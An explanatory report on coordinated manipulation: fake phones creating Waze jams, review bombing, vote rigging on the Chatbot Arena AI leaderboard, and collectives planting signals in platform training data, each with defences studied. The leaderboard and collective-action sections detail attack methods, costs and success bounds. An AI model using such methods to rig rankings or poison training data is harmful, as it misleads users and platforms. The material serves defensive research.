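The simulated service had no record of past traffic and didn't filter out suspicious reports, so the 20% figure is probably too high for a commercial app that does both. It is an estimate of the effect of a successful attack, and doesn't show how often attacks would succeed.

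### Proof that two phones have met

One remedy is to check that each phone is where it claims to be. Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested that Waze ask the mobile network which antenna was carrying the phone. Wang and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither the network operators nor new hardware, and they based it on the fact that a simulated phone can't physically meet a real one. It works as follows:

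1. When two phones report positions within about 80 metres of each other, Waze tells one of them to broadcast a random, changing network name over Wi-Fi.
2. The other phone sends back the name it receives. A forged position is no help here, because only a phone within radio range can pick up the name.
3. If the name is right, Waze stores a *co-location edge*, a record that the two phones were once close together. Repeated meetings give the edge more weight.
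4. Over time the edges link up into a *proximity graph*, a network of which phones have met. A few trusted points anchor it, such as hotel Wi-Fi networks with known addresses.
5. An algorithm called SybilRank starts from the trusted points and calculates how likely a short random walk along the edges is to end at each phone. After an adjustment for the number of edges a phone has, a low probability means a low trust score.

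An attacker can invent any number of meetings between simulated phones because the attacker controls both phones. But the simulated phones connect to everyone else only through real phones that the attacker has carried past other people. Few random walks cross these limited connections, so the whole cluster of simulated phones gets low scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the radio part on a highway, with two cars averaging 65 mph. The second phone picked up the name 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

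They could test the graph only in simulation, with 10,000 real users and 1,000 false ones, because no public record of people's movements was large enough. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen false phone gets a lower trust score than a randomly chosen real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the attacker had one real phone, accuracy stayed above 0.983, even if that phone had made 50,000 connections with real users. To reduce accuracy to 0.5, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones and people to drive them all around.

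Those figures are for large clusters, but a false jam on a quiet street needs only a handful of phones. With 20 false phones in the graph, the result was 0.90, which Wang and colleagues count as a success. Among 10,000 real users, though, that means about 1,000 look more suspicious than the average false phone, and Waze couldn't ban everyone who looks that suspicious. The Technion team needed just 15 simulated drivers, so the method would work much better against large groups of false cars than against the kind of attack that had succeeded.

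This defense also burdens honest users. The Wi-Fi scan takes only a second or two and Waze would need it only occasionally, but some users will refuse permission, and new users start without any edges. Wang and colleagues propose that Waze give these users' reports less weight, and lift the restriction on new users once they have made a trip and come near other phones. For an honest user flagged by mistake, this is a mild penalty and much easier to justify than closing the account.

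Weckert's phones would have passed the Wi-Fi test because they were real and were on the street they reported, so they could have exchanged names with any phone that went by. With SIM cards, they would probably have passed a check with the mobile network too. The graph might have ranked them low if they had exchanged names with few phones outside the group, but new phones belonging to one family would look much the same. Since their reports were accurate, Google would instead have to correct its count by treating phones that move together as one vehicle. That would also keep a slow bus full of passengers from looking like a queue of cars.

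### What has changed since

Waze made several changes after hearing from Wang and colleagues. By October 2015, the app was sending positions only while the user was driving. In 2016, it began to require a code sent by text message before showing identifying details of nearby users, and it later removed the identifiers that had let outsiders recognise the same driver across trips. These measures mainly addressed a different weakness the team had found, which let strangers track individual drivers. Checking phone numbers also makes false accounts more expensive, but the researchers got past the check in a test, and it can't verify where a phone is. The researchers also told Waze about the proximity graph, but don't report that the company adopted it.

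In a response to Weckert quoted by Digital Trends, Google said its traffic data comes from "a variety of sources", including phones with location services turned on and contributions from users. According to Tavori and colleagues, the company didn't explicitly filter out a cartload of phones at the time. Five years later, Söderhäll and colleagues wrote that they knew of no commercial navigation app that had deployed a method to prevent or detect Sybil devices. That is weak evidence that the apps had no defenses, because a company with a working detector has good reason to keep quiet about it. A passing car could also clear Weckert's jam, which suggests that Google had at least some protection against slow phones, intended or not.

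Academic researchers have continued to work on detection. KTH lists a 2024 paper by Eryonucu and Papadimitratos on verifying that devices are present. The National Supercomputer Centre's *Detecting Sybil and Fake Users in mobile crowdsensing systems* describes a project led by Eryonucu on spotting false users with machine learning, which was due to run until March 2026.

Tavori and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't come from phones. They used New York City's public street cameras to count vehicles in Manhattan, and compared the counts with traffic levels that the company TomTom derives from GPS data. For each camera, their software learned how the counts and TomTom's levels normally vary together. It raised an alert when the GPS data kept showing more congestion than the number of vehicles in view could explain.

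To test it, they took nine days of data from April 2025 and added false congestion to the GPS figures from the sixth day on. They measured congestion from 0 to 1, as the fraction of a road's free-flowing speed that drivers had lost. An increase of 0.01 set off alerts at 18.8% of the cameras, 0.05 at 91.5%, and 0.10 at about 99%. On a street with a free-flowing speed of 50 km/h, 0.05 is a slowdown of 2.5 km/h, far less than the drop to 27.5 km/h in the earlier example.

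The test made detection easier in two ways. The detector adds up evidence over time, and the false congestion stayed in place for days, while the jams on Waze lasted between 20 minutes and an hour. The team also left out about 15% of the cameras because their unstable feeds could set off false alarms, so the detection rates apply only to cameras with more stable feeds.

Cameras don't cover every street. Where one is missing, the system can check whether nearby cameras also show heavy traffic. When the median camera in Manhattan was busy, at least one of the five nearest cameras was also busy about 97% of the time. The method was less reliable near bridges and tunnels, where the nearest camera in Manhattan may be recording quite different traffic. It would probably also be less reliable in suburbs and villages, which have fewer cameras and where one or two false cars can be enough to mislead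 the app.

A camera could have caught Weckert by showing a person with a cart on an empty street. But a camera check might also have raised an alarm over the May Day demonstration, when phones moved slowly and few cars were in view. Drivers were right to avoid that street because it was full of people. Tavori and colleagues therefore treat an alert as a reason to inspect the road, which is safer than automatically deleting the jam from the map.

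## How do coordinated reviews and votes distort ratings?

A review site has only its reviewers' opinions to show how many stars a restaurant deserves, and anyone may legitimately hold a low one. It has no independent check like the street camera that can expose a false traffic jam. Reading a single review can reveal abuse or advertising, but usually not whether a one-star rating reflects a bad dinner or a coordinated campaign.

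### Three explanations for the same spike

When dozens of extreme ratings reach one page within a few days, somebody may have paid for them. Retail Brew's *Yelp names and shames with crackdown on fake reviews* (2023) describes a shop that offered a free cold treat to customers who could show it a Yelp review. A user sent Yelp a photo of the sign, and Yelp put a pop-up warning on the shop's page. These reviewers had probably been to the shop, but the reward made their praise unreliable, and the reviews alone might never have revealed the offer.

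The ratings may instead come from *brigading*, in which a group acts together to post reviews, votes or reports on one target. When the reviews are negative, this is usually called *review bombing*. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled for Masterpiece Cakeshop, a Colorado bakery whose owner had refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple. Supporters and opponents of the owner then filled the bakery's Yelp page with reviews about the case instead of the cakes. If many people care about a cause, brigading can happen without payment or Sybil accounts.

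Sincere complaints can also produce a burst of low ratings that looks like a campaign. When the video game Hollow Knight: Silksong came out in September 2025, its Chinese-language reviews on the game shop Steam quickly turned mostly negative, largely because of a poor translation that players had all encountered at the same time. The developer, Team Cherry, acknowledged the problem and promised a better translation.

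Extreme scores don't show which explanation is right. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) notes that the number of online ratings rises at the very low end of the scale even without an attack, because upset customers are more likely to write. It describes review bombing as coordinated on forums such as Reddit, often with several accounts per person. The evidence that distinguishes the cases usually comes from outside the ratings, such as a photo of a sign, a court ruling in the news or a translation that anyone can read. A single event can also attract all three kinds of review.

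### What sixty one-star reviews do to an average

Take a restaurant with 140 five-star, 40 four-star and 20 three-star reviews. Its mean rating is:

(140 × 5 + 40 × 4 + 20 × 3) / 200 = 4.6

Sixty one-star reviews bring the mean down to 980 / 260 = 3.77. Two common alternatives, the median and the *trimmed mean*, are harder to distort. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of ratings from each end and averages the rest, which here is the middle half.

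| Rating method | Before | After 60 one-star reviews | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.60 | 3.77 | 3.40 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean of the middle half | 4.90 | 4.46 | 3.80 |

After sixty one-star reviews, the trimmed mean falls by 0.44, about half as much as the plain mean. Trimming discards all sixty, but they take the place of three-star reviews that would otherwise have been discarded, and those now count toward the score. With 100 one-star reviews, 25 survive the trimming and the score drops much faster. The median stays at 5 until there are as many other ratings as the 140 five-star ones, which takes 80 attackers.

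If the sixty reviewers had all fallen ill after eating there, the numbers in the table would be the same. The median would still be 5, although nearly a quarter of reviewers had given the lowest possible rating, and the trimmed mean would still be 4.46, with all sixty of their reviews left out of the average. A robust average resists a hostile minority by discounting any minority, honest or not. The median also hides ordinary differences between restaurants, since it gives this one the same score as one that every customer gave five stars.

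Weighting reviewers differently is less blunt. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, built an adjusted average for Yelp that accounts for differences in reviewers' strictness and accuracy, the influence of earlier reviews, and changes in a restaurant's quality. A one-star rating from someone who gives every restaurant one star then adds little information. But the method needs a record for each reviewer, and a new account has none, whether someone opened it for a brigade or to report a real case of food poisoning.

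### Do ratings change what customers do?

Good restaurants have both high ratings and full tables, so a simple comparison can't show that one causes the other. Yelp rounded average ratings to the nearest half star, which let Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, compare restaurants with nearly the same average but different displayed ratings. A restaurant averaging 3.74 showed 3.5 stars and one averaging 3.76 showed 4, though their customers were about equally satisfied. An extra displayed half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often.

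*Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, by the economist Michael Luca, used the same rounding and found that one more star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5–9%. The effect was limited to independent restaurants, presumably because customers already knew what to expect from chains.

Rounding also makes some false reviews matter far more than others. In the example, the first 21 one-star reviews would leave the displayed rating at 4.5, the 22nd would lower it to 4, and the 62nd would lower it to 3.5. A small group can therefore do significant damage if the restaurant's average is already just above a rounding threshold.

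These studies measured small differences in ordinary ratings. A public review bombing may work differently because customers may hear about the dispute and discount the score. Valve, which owns Steam, says in *User Reviews*, part of its Steamworks guidance for developers, that it hasn't seen a correlation between review bombs and purchasing. However, it gives no figures and already leaves many such reviews out of its scores. Buyers of a well-known game, like customers of a chain restaurant, may also have plenty of other information.

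Steam's scores can still trigger an automatic rule that makes a game less likely to appear among the shop's featured titles if fewer than 40% of its reviews are positive. A game with 900 positive and 100 negative reviews would need more than 1,250 further negative reviews to fall below that threshold, so the rule is mostly a risk for games with few or mixed reviews.

### Making reviewers earn their influence

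A site could also let accounts move a rating only after they have proved useful. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm for this, the *influence limiter*. They designed it for recommender systems, which predict how much a particular user will like an item. It works as follows:

1. Each time someone rates an item, the system updates its prediction for the user and records how far that rating moved it.
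2. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether each earlier rating had brought the prediction closer to the user's verdict or further from it.
3. Ratings that reduced the error add to a rater's credit, and ratings that increased it use credit up.
4. The system scales down the rater's next rating so that the most harm it could do is no more than the rater's credit plus a small allowance, c/n.

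Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will tolerate, measured as added prediction error. If c is 1 and n is 100, a new account can do at most 0.01 of damage. An account can gain more influence only by rating accurately. Once its ratings have removed 0.30 of error, it can do up to 0.31 of damage. An attacker with 100 accounts can therefore do at most 1 unit of net damage, however many items they rate. This limit doesn't depend on the number of honest raters.

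The limit applies to the net total over all items, so a group could build up credit by rating a hundred restaurants accurately and then use it to distort the rating of one. Users would still have gained overall, but the owner of that restaurant would be harmed.

The limiter also discards information from genuine raters, who look the same as attackers at first. The loss per genuine rater grows with log(n/c). With c at 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only doubles the logarithm. Resnick and Sami proved that no algorithm with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better in the worst case. An informed rater and a random guesser are hard to tell apart until both have rated many items, so a system that limits the guesser must also limit the informed rater. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a robust system has to discard everything genuine raters contribute.

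The guarantee covers only the immediate change in a prediction. Recommender systems also use old ratings to interpret new ones, so a false rating can cause later errors that the limiter doesn't count. The limiter would also suit a restaurant page less well than a film service, because many diners write only one or two reviews and never build up credit.

A large enough group of coordinated raters can defeat even a system designed to weigh its raters. X's Community Notes lets users write corrections to posts, and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters coordinating to mark down helpful notes with a particular slant. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every such note that should have been published. This kind of attack can be noticed because fewer notes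 with that slant appear. Raters who mark down helpful notes of every kind are harder to spot.

### How platforms respond to a spike

Under a policy from March 2019, a team at Valve investigates unusual review activity on Steam and, if it finds an off-topic review bomb, marks the dates and leaves all reviews from that period out of the game's score, according to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*. The reviews stay on the page, and users can choose a score that includes them, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores* reports. Valve therefore doesn't have to decide who took part. However, legitimate reviews from the same dates also stop counting, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores* points out.

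Under Steamworks rules, whether a review counts toward the score depends partly on its subject. Complaints about a broken feature or a new bug stay in the score, so the complaints about Silksong's translation should count. A single off-topic review also counts, although moderators may make it less visible. The same off-topic review can therefore count on a quiet day but not during a review bomb, and no check that examines each request separately could distinguish the two cases.

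Deciding what is off-topic is harder. In 2019 Valve counted complaints about copy protection and licence terms as off-topic, reasoning that most players don't care about them. Valve now says in its guidance that customers' views of a game's business practices are valid feedback. When the 2019 policy came out, Game Developer named the Taiwanese horror game Devotion as the latest target of review bombing. Chinese players had found an insult to their president hidden in the game, but the insult had little to do with the game's quality.

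Requiring proof of purchase keeps out people who have never used the product. Steam counts a review towards the score only if the reviewer bought the game on Steam and has played it. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* describes a looser rule at the review site Metacritic, where any registered user can rate a game. In 2019 the film site Rotten Tomatoes added a separate audience score for people whose ticket purchase it can confirm, and Amazon labels reviews from customers who bought the item there. At $15 a ticket, sixty confirmed ratings would cost a brigade $900. But a seller who pays for reviews can also pay for the purchases, and angry owners of a game, like those of Devotion, pass the check. The check also excludes honest customers who bought elsewhere, including players who activated a Steam key from another shop.

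Restaurant reviews usually come without a receipt, so Yelp relies more on alerts and freezes. If a business attracts public attention and its page shows an unusual spike in activity, staff may temporarily block new reviews and post a notice that reviews must reflect firsthand experience. Yelp reports that in 2025 it placed more than 1,190 alerts for unusual activity and 266 for businesses linked to accusations of discrimination. It removed more than 80,000 reviews in these cases, or about 55 per alert, which is close to the sixty in the restaurant example. Viral social media posts led to 75% of the incidents. In 2024, Yelp placed 920 such alerts and removed more than 56,900 reviews.

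Yelp treats bought reviews, which a US federal rule also prohibits, as a separate problem. In 2025 it placed 128 alerts after receiving evidence that someone had offered an incentive for reviews. It placed another 363 after a large number of suspicious positive reviews came from one IP address, or after reviews came from users who might belong to a group that trades them. It also closed nearly 2,000 accounts over review exchanges and similar activity. Algorithms that find groups of reviewers can help with such cases.

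A freeze on reviews stops a coordinated group without requiring the platform to tell its members from real customers, but it also blocks a customer who had a bad meal that week. Yelp's totals count removals, so they don't show how many of the removed reviews were sincere. Google's *Consumer Alerts* describes similar measures on Google Maps, including banners, temporary limits on posting and hidden reviews. Some restrictions there last longer, and Google's *Posting Restrictions* gives police stations and prisons as examples. Those restrictions limit abuse, but they also remove an outlet for complaints about officials.

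### Votes that rank AI models

AI companies care about public rankings much as restaurants do. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. Visitors may prefer either answer, so no single vote is wrong in itself.

Arena turns the votes into scores with a method called Bradley–Terry, which looks for the scores that best explain all the results together. On its usual scale, a model with score x should beat one with score y with probability:

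P = 1 / (1 + 10^((y − x)/400))

A ten-point lead on the leaderboard corresponds to winning only 51.4% of votes, so neighbours can be almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model in one set of Arena data. This shows how little may separate first place from second, but not how many votes an attack would need, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes and an attacker can't delete other people's votes. On another benchmark, MT-bench, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

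An attacker who wants to promote one model first has to recognise it behind the anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then simulated an attacker who voted only when the target seemed to be present, using a copy of the leaderboard and about 1.7 million real votes:

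| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker submits far more prompts than votes because the target is one of many models and rarely comes up. Models with many votes are harder to move in the ranking. Pushing the third-placed model down one place took 3,125 votes, partly because it already had more than 77,000.

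An attacker doesn't have to wait for the target model to appear. The ranking method fits all scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's position. If the target is fourth, a vote against the third-placed model narrows the gap between them. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who used every vote to help the target, whether or not it appeared. With 20,000 votes, the target rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included it. The target still rose five or six places in a test where it never appeared in the attacker's comparisons.

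Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to raise a model's rank. In the tests with 20,000 votes, the simulated attacker knew which models were answering and promoted models that ranked well below the top. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. Both teams kept their false votes off the real site. In January 2025 the operator said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

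A ranking can also mislead without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and withhold the weaker scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 scores will tend to overstate the model's quality even if every vote is honest, and a search for coordinated voters wouldn't reveal that.

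### Defending the leaderboard

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* treats defence as a matter of cost. If an attack takes N actions and each account can perform m before the site blocks it, the attacker pays:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

The last term is the cost of building the classifier, which the researchers put at $440. Without defences, an attacker would pay little else. If each account were limited to 100 actions, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts to submit the 206,000 prompts in the table. If the site also gave less weight to repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time, at about $2.20 each. The prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first would then cost roughly $450,000, which would deter a prankster but might not deter a company with a model to promote.

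Another defence compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users. It catches attackers who favour the target and otherwise vote at random, but attackers can avoid detection by following the public ranking whenever the target is absent. To counter this, the researchers propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them also reproduces the alterations and stands out. Larger alterations make copying easier to detect but make the published ranking less accurate.

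Min and colleagues found similar limits. When their attacker voted normally about 20% of the time, detection accuracy fell to 20%, and the target model's gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results, a method that works even if the attacker spreads the votes over many accounts. Even with the strictest filter, the target gained six or seven places. Such a filter has the same drawback as a trimmed mean, because it also removes honest votes from people who prefer the less popular model.

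By May 2025, the operator's safeguards included bot checks on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each internet address and a delay before publication, according to LMArena (2025), since renamed Arena. It planned to add statistical methods and optional logins. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists later changes. In July 2025, stronger filters for repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes, and filters for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity caught just under 4%. In September, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. It applied its filters more consistently from January 2026, which changed the rankings only slightly. In March, it limited votes on AI-generated videos to the person who wrote the prompt.

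Arena says the September filter targets users who vote arbitrarily, which is a different problem from a group that votes carefully towards a goal. Arena has also grown to more than 82 million votes across its leaderboards, so the figures from the 2025 simulations probably no longer apply to models with long records. New models are more exposed because, under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), they can join the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes. If a model collected its votes before its public release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

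In 2025 Arena promised to release every vote behind its public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the ranking, but under its 2026 policy it promises only a fraction of its data. Publishing fewer votes may hinder attackers, because the more effective of the two attack methods that Min and colleagues tested in their realistic simulation uses past votes. The other method needs only the scores, which Arena has to publish anyway. Publishing fewer votes also makes it harder for outsiders to look for signs of an attack.

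## How many coordinated users does it take to steer a learning system?

Many platforms train a model on data their users submit, then apply it to new cases, such as sorting résumés or recommending songs. A group that changes its own data can therefore affect how the platform later treats people outside the group. As with the #DeclineNow drivers, each member does only what any user is allowed to do, such as laying out a résumé in an unusual way.

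### A model of collective action

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out the model that most later work builds on. A *collective* is a group of users who agree to change their behaviour or data in order to move a platform's algorithm. Each user supplies one record (x, y), where x might be the text of a résumé and y the skill attached to it. A share α of the users join the collective and change their records by an agreed rule:

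h(x, y) = (g(x), y*)

Here g adds a *signal*, such as a rare formatting symbol, and y* is the label the collective wants the platform to connect with it. The platform can't tell members from other users, so it trains on a mixture of ordinary data, P₀, and the collective's changed data, P*:

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

Training produces a classifier f, which assigns a label to any record. The collective's success is the probability that an ordinary record gets the wanted label once someone has added the signal:

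S(α) = Pr[f(g(x)) = y*], with x drawn from P₀

If the target label is "software developer" and the success rate is 90%, the system will classify nine in ten people who put the symbol in their résumés as software developers.

### The guarantee, and why rare signals matter

Hardt and colleagues proved a lower bound on success. In a 2024 revision, Hardt and colleagues corrected the part that deals with imperfect classifiers. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, state the bound as:

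S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

- α is the collective's share of the users.
- ξ is the share of ordinary records that already carry the signal.
- Δ is the target label's handicap. For each version of the signal, take the probability of the most common label in ordinary data and subtract the probability of the target label. Δ is the largest of these gaps.
- ε measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one for its training data. It is 0 for the best classifier, and the formula needs it to be below ½.

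The bound assumes that members are a random sample of users, that they can change both the features and the label of their records, and that the platform trains on everything it receives.

With a perfect classifier (ε = 0) and the largest possible handicap (Δ = 1), the bound takes the simpler form that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

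| Ordinary records with the signal | Collective of 0.1% | Collective of 1% | Collective of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| 1% | no guarantee | 1.0% | 91.0% |

In an idealised model where the platform learns every pattern in its data perfectly, a collective must be about ten times as common as its signal is in ordinary data to be sure of 90% success. If the signal never occurs in ordinary data, a collective of any size is guaranteed to succeed.

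Among a million users, a 1% collective supplies 10,000 records with the signal. If 0.1% of ordinary records also carry it, the other 990,000 users supply 990. The signal can come in many versions, since résumés with the same symbol still differ from one another. The collective loses a version only if at least as many ordinary records as collective records contain it. Ordinary users can match at most 990 of the collective's 10,000 records, so the collective keeps at least 9,010 of them, or 90.1%.

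A 0.1% collective has 1,000 records against 999 from ordinary users, so ordinary users could match nearly all of them. But that requires every ordinary record with the signal to carry the same rival label, and the records to be spread across the versions in the way that hurts the collective most. If all records with the signal looked identical to the classifier, the collective's 1,000 would outnumber the other 999 and the collective would succeed every time. If the strongest rival label led the target by only 20 percentage points, the guarantee would rise from 0.1% to 80%. It would therefore be a mistake for a platform to treat a low guarantee as a safe limit, because it means only that success is unproven.

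Members often can't choose their own labels. They can then add the signal only to records that already have the target label, and the bound depends on p, the lowest probability of that label for any kind of ordinary record. With a perfect classifier it becomes:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ

If p is 10% and 0.1% of ordinary records carry the signal, the guarantee for a 1% collective falls from 90% to 10%. Restoring it to 90% would take a 9% collective.

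### Résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model on 25,000 of them to predict up to ten IT skills for each person, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with different collectives and settings. Members of each simulated collective inserted a rare symbol every 20 words and changed their label to the target skill. The researchers then added the symbol to résumés the model had not seen.

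The collective could reliably control the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. The spacing of the symbol made little difference. This fits the theory, because a symbol that nobody else uses is rare no matter how often it appears in one document.

When members could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, depending on how common the skill was. This got the skill onto the model's list of predictions, but didn't consistently make it the top one. They were much better at making it the top prediction after the researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones, which weakened the competing patterns. Shorter training made both kinds of collective less successful.

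The 0.5% figure comes from one dataset and may not carry over to a platform with millions of users. Hardt and colleagues cite Manoj and Blum's result that a fixed number of altered records can be enough in two-label problems, if the model can memorise enough unusual examples. In that case, the share an attacker needs would shrink as the platform grew.

Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner applied the idea to music recommendations, where fans reorder their playlists to promote a song by a little-known artist. One changed playlist has little effect, so the method needs many participants, but they need very little technical skill. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the strategy barely affects the quality of the service and that other users' recommendations stay largely the same. The campaign is therefore fairly harmless to other listeners, but it is also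 hard for the operator to notice, because a check on the overall quality of recommendations would show almost no change.

### Can a collective predict its own success?

A real collective doesn't know how common its signal is among other users, or which labels it has to beat. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, showed how members can estimate both by pooling their original records before they change anything. Apart from terms for sampling error and an imperfect classifier, a collective wins a version v of the signal when:

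α × q(v) > (1 − α) × d(v)

Here q(v) is the share of the collective's changed records that show version v, and d(v) is the strongest rival label's lead over the target label on that version, as a share of all ordinary records. As the collective grows, it wins one version after another, so its guaranteed success rises in steps. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so quadrupling the membership halves it.

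Gauthier and colleagues tested this on simulated evaluations of cars, which a platform used to learn whether a car was Excellent, Good, Average or Poor. The collective wanted a particular type of diesel SUV to be rated Poor. With a million records in the training data, the collective needed to be about 10% according to the bound, but just under 5% was enough in practice.

The dataset's totals explain most of that figure. Just under 7% of the cars already matched the description, or about 70,000 in a million. Some 44,000 of those were rated Excellent and only 6,000 Poor, so the collective had to add roughly 38,000 Poor ratings to overtake the Excellent ones. This is close to an ordinary vote, and it takes far more people than the résumé attack because the signal is common. The collective needed only about 3% when its aim was to stop the model from rating these SUVs Excellent, because many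 were already rated Good and Excellent had a smaller lead over that rating.

In the car experiments, the model already rated these SUVs Excellent without any collective, so a group that wanted that rating succeeded 100% of the time at any size. The bound still gave small groups no guarantee of success, because they had too few records to be sure what everyone else had submitted.

When the collective's share of the platform was held fixed, the guarantee improved as the platform grew from 500,000 to two million records. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more exposed. The comparison shows that a bigger collective can predict its success better, but not that a smaller share would be enough to succeed. To keep the same share of the larger platform, the organisers would have to recruit four times as many people.

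All these estimates assume that members resemble other users. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who join a campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them, so their pooled data would misrepresent the platform.

### When several collectives act at once

In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Karahalios and colleagues put two groups into the résumé experiment, each with its own signal and target. Groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to nearly 25% when both acted. They could interfere with each other even when they used different symbols, possibly because the model treated the symbols as similar.

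*Sync or Sink* extends the original bound to cover this. With a perfect classifier, the guarantee for a collective of size α₁ in the presence of another of size α₂ is:

S(α₁) ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) × ω × Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) × ξ × Δ

Here ω is the share of the second group's records that carry the first group's signal, and Δ₂ is the target label's handicap among those records. Suppose each group has 1% of users, the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data, and both handicaps are 1. The guarantee drops from 90% to 80% if a tenth of the second group's records carry the first group's signal, and disappears if all of them do.

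*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) generalised the theory to any number of groups. Groups of equal size that plant the same label on the same signal count as one large collective. If they use unrelated signals, each relies only on its own members, so splitting a movement into four leaves each group with a quarter of the strength. If they attach different labels to the same signal, they cancel each other's guarantees.

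In simulations, four collectives together controlled 40% of 500,000 records. When the collectives were of similar size, their average guaranteed success was 97% if they wanted the same label, but nearly zero if they wanted different labels.

Battiloro and colleagues also checked the bound against classifiers they trained on synthetic data and US census records. Gradient-boosted trees, a common method for tabular data, met or exceeded the bound in all 60 configurations. Logistic regression, a simpler method, did so in 58. The test was less demanding than these counts suggest, because in 17 of the 60 configurations the bound guaranteed nothing, so any result would have met it.

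### Mistakes and free riders

Some members of a real group will misread instructions. *Sync or Sink* treats these members as a second group with a slightly different signal, so the same formula applies. In its résumé experiments, some members used the wrong symbol, put it in the wrong place or attached a random label. The success of a collective with 0.5% of the data fell from nearly 100% to below 60% when enough members got both the symbol and the label wrong. It fell much less when they made mistakes only in the text.

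A collective contributing 0.25% of the training data with a 10% error rate did better than one contributing 0.5% with a 40% error rate. In a training set of 20,000 résumés, that means 45 correct records out of 50 beat 60 out of 100, so the larger group's mistakes must have actively undermined its effort. A random label on a similar-looking signal teaches the model to connect that signal with something else. Clear instructions can therefore help an organiser more than extra recruits.

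Organisers also have to persuade people to join. In a simple model that Hardt and colleagues describe, membership has a cost c, and outsiders enjoy a fraction γ of the benefit that members get. Joining pays only if:

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If the burden of joining equals a fifth of the benefit of complete success, and outsiders get three-quarters of what members get, success has to exceed 80% before anyone gains by joining. With a signal found in 0.1% of ordinary data, the simple bound guarantees that level of success once about 0.5% of users have joined. Members need another motive, such as loyalty or payment, until the collective reaches that size, after which it can sustain itself because everyone who joins is better off.

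### Does privacy protection stop collectives?

*Differential privacy* is a method that limits how much any one record can affect what a model reveals. Take two datasets, d and d′, that differ in a single record. For a training method M and any set of possible results R, it requires:

Pr[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ eᵇ × Pr[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ

Here b is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving more protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In the usual training method, the platform caps each record's influence at every step and then adds random noise.

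The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it has the same weakness against groups as a per-request check. Leaving δ aside, a budget of b lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of at most eᵇ, and k records by at most eᵏᵇ. With a budget of 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one person, but for 100 people it is e¹⁰⁰, which rules out almost nothing. Any protection against a group has to come from the side effects of the caps and the noise.

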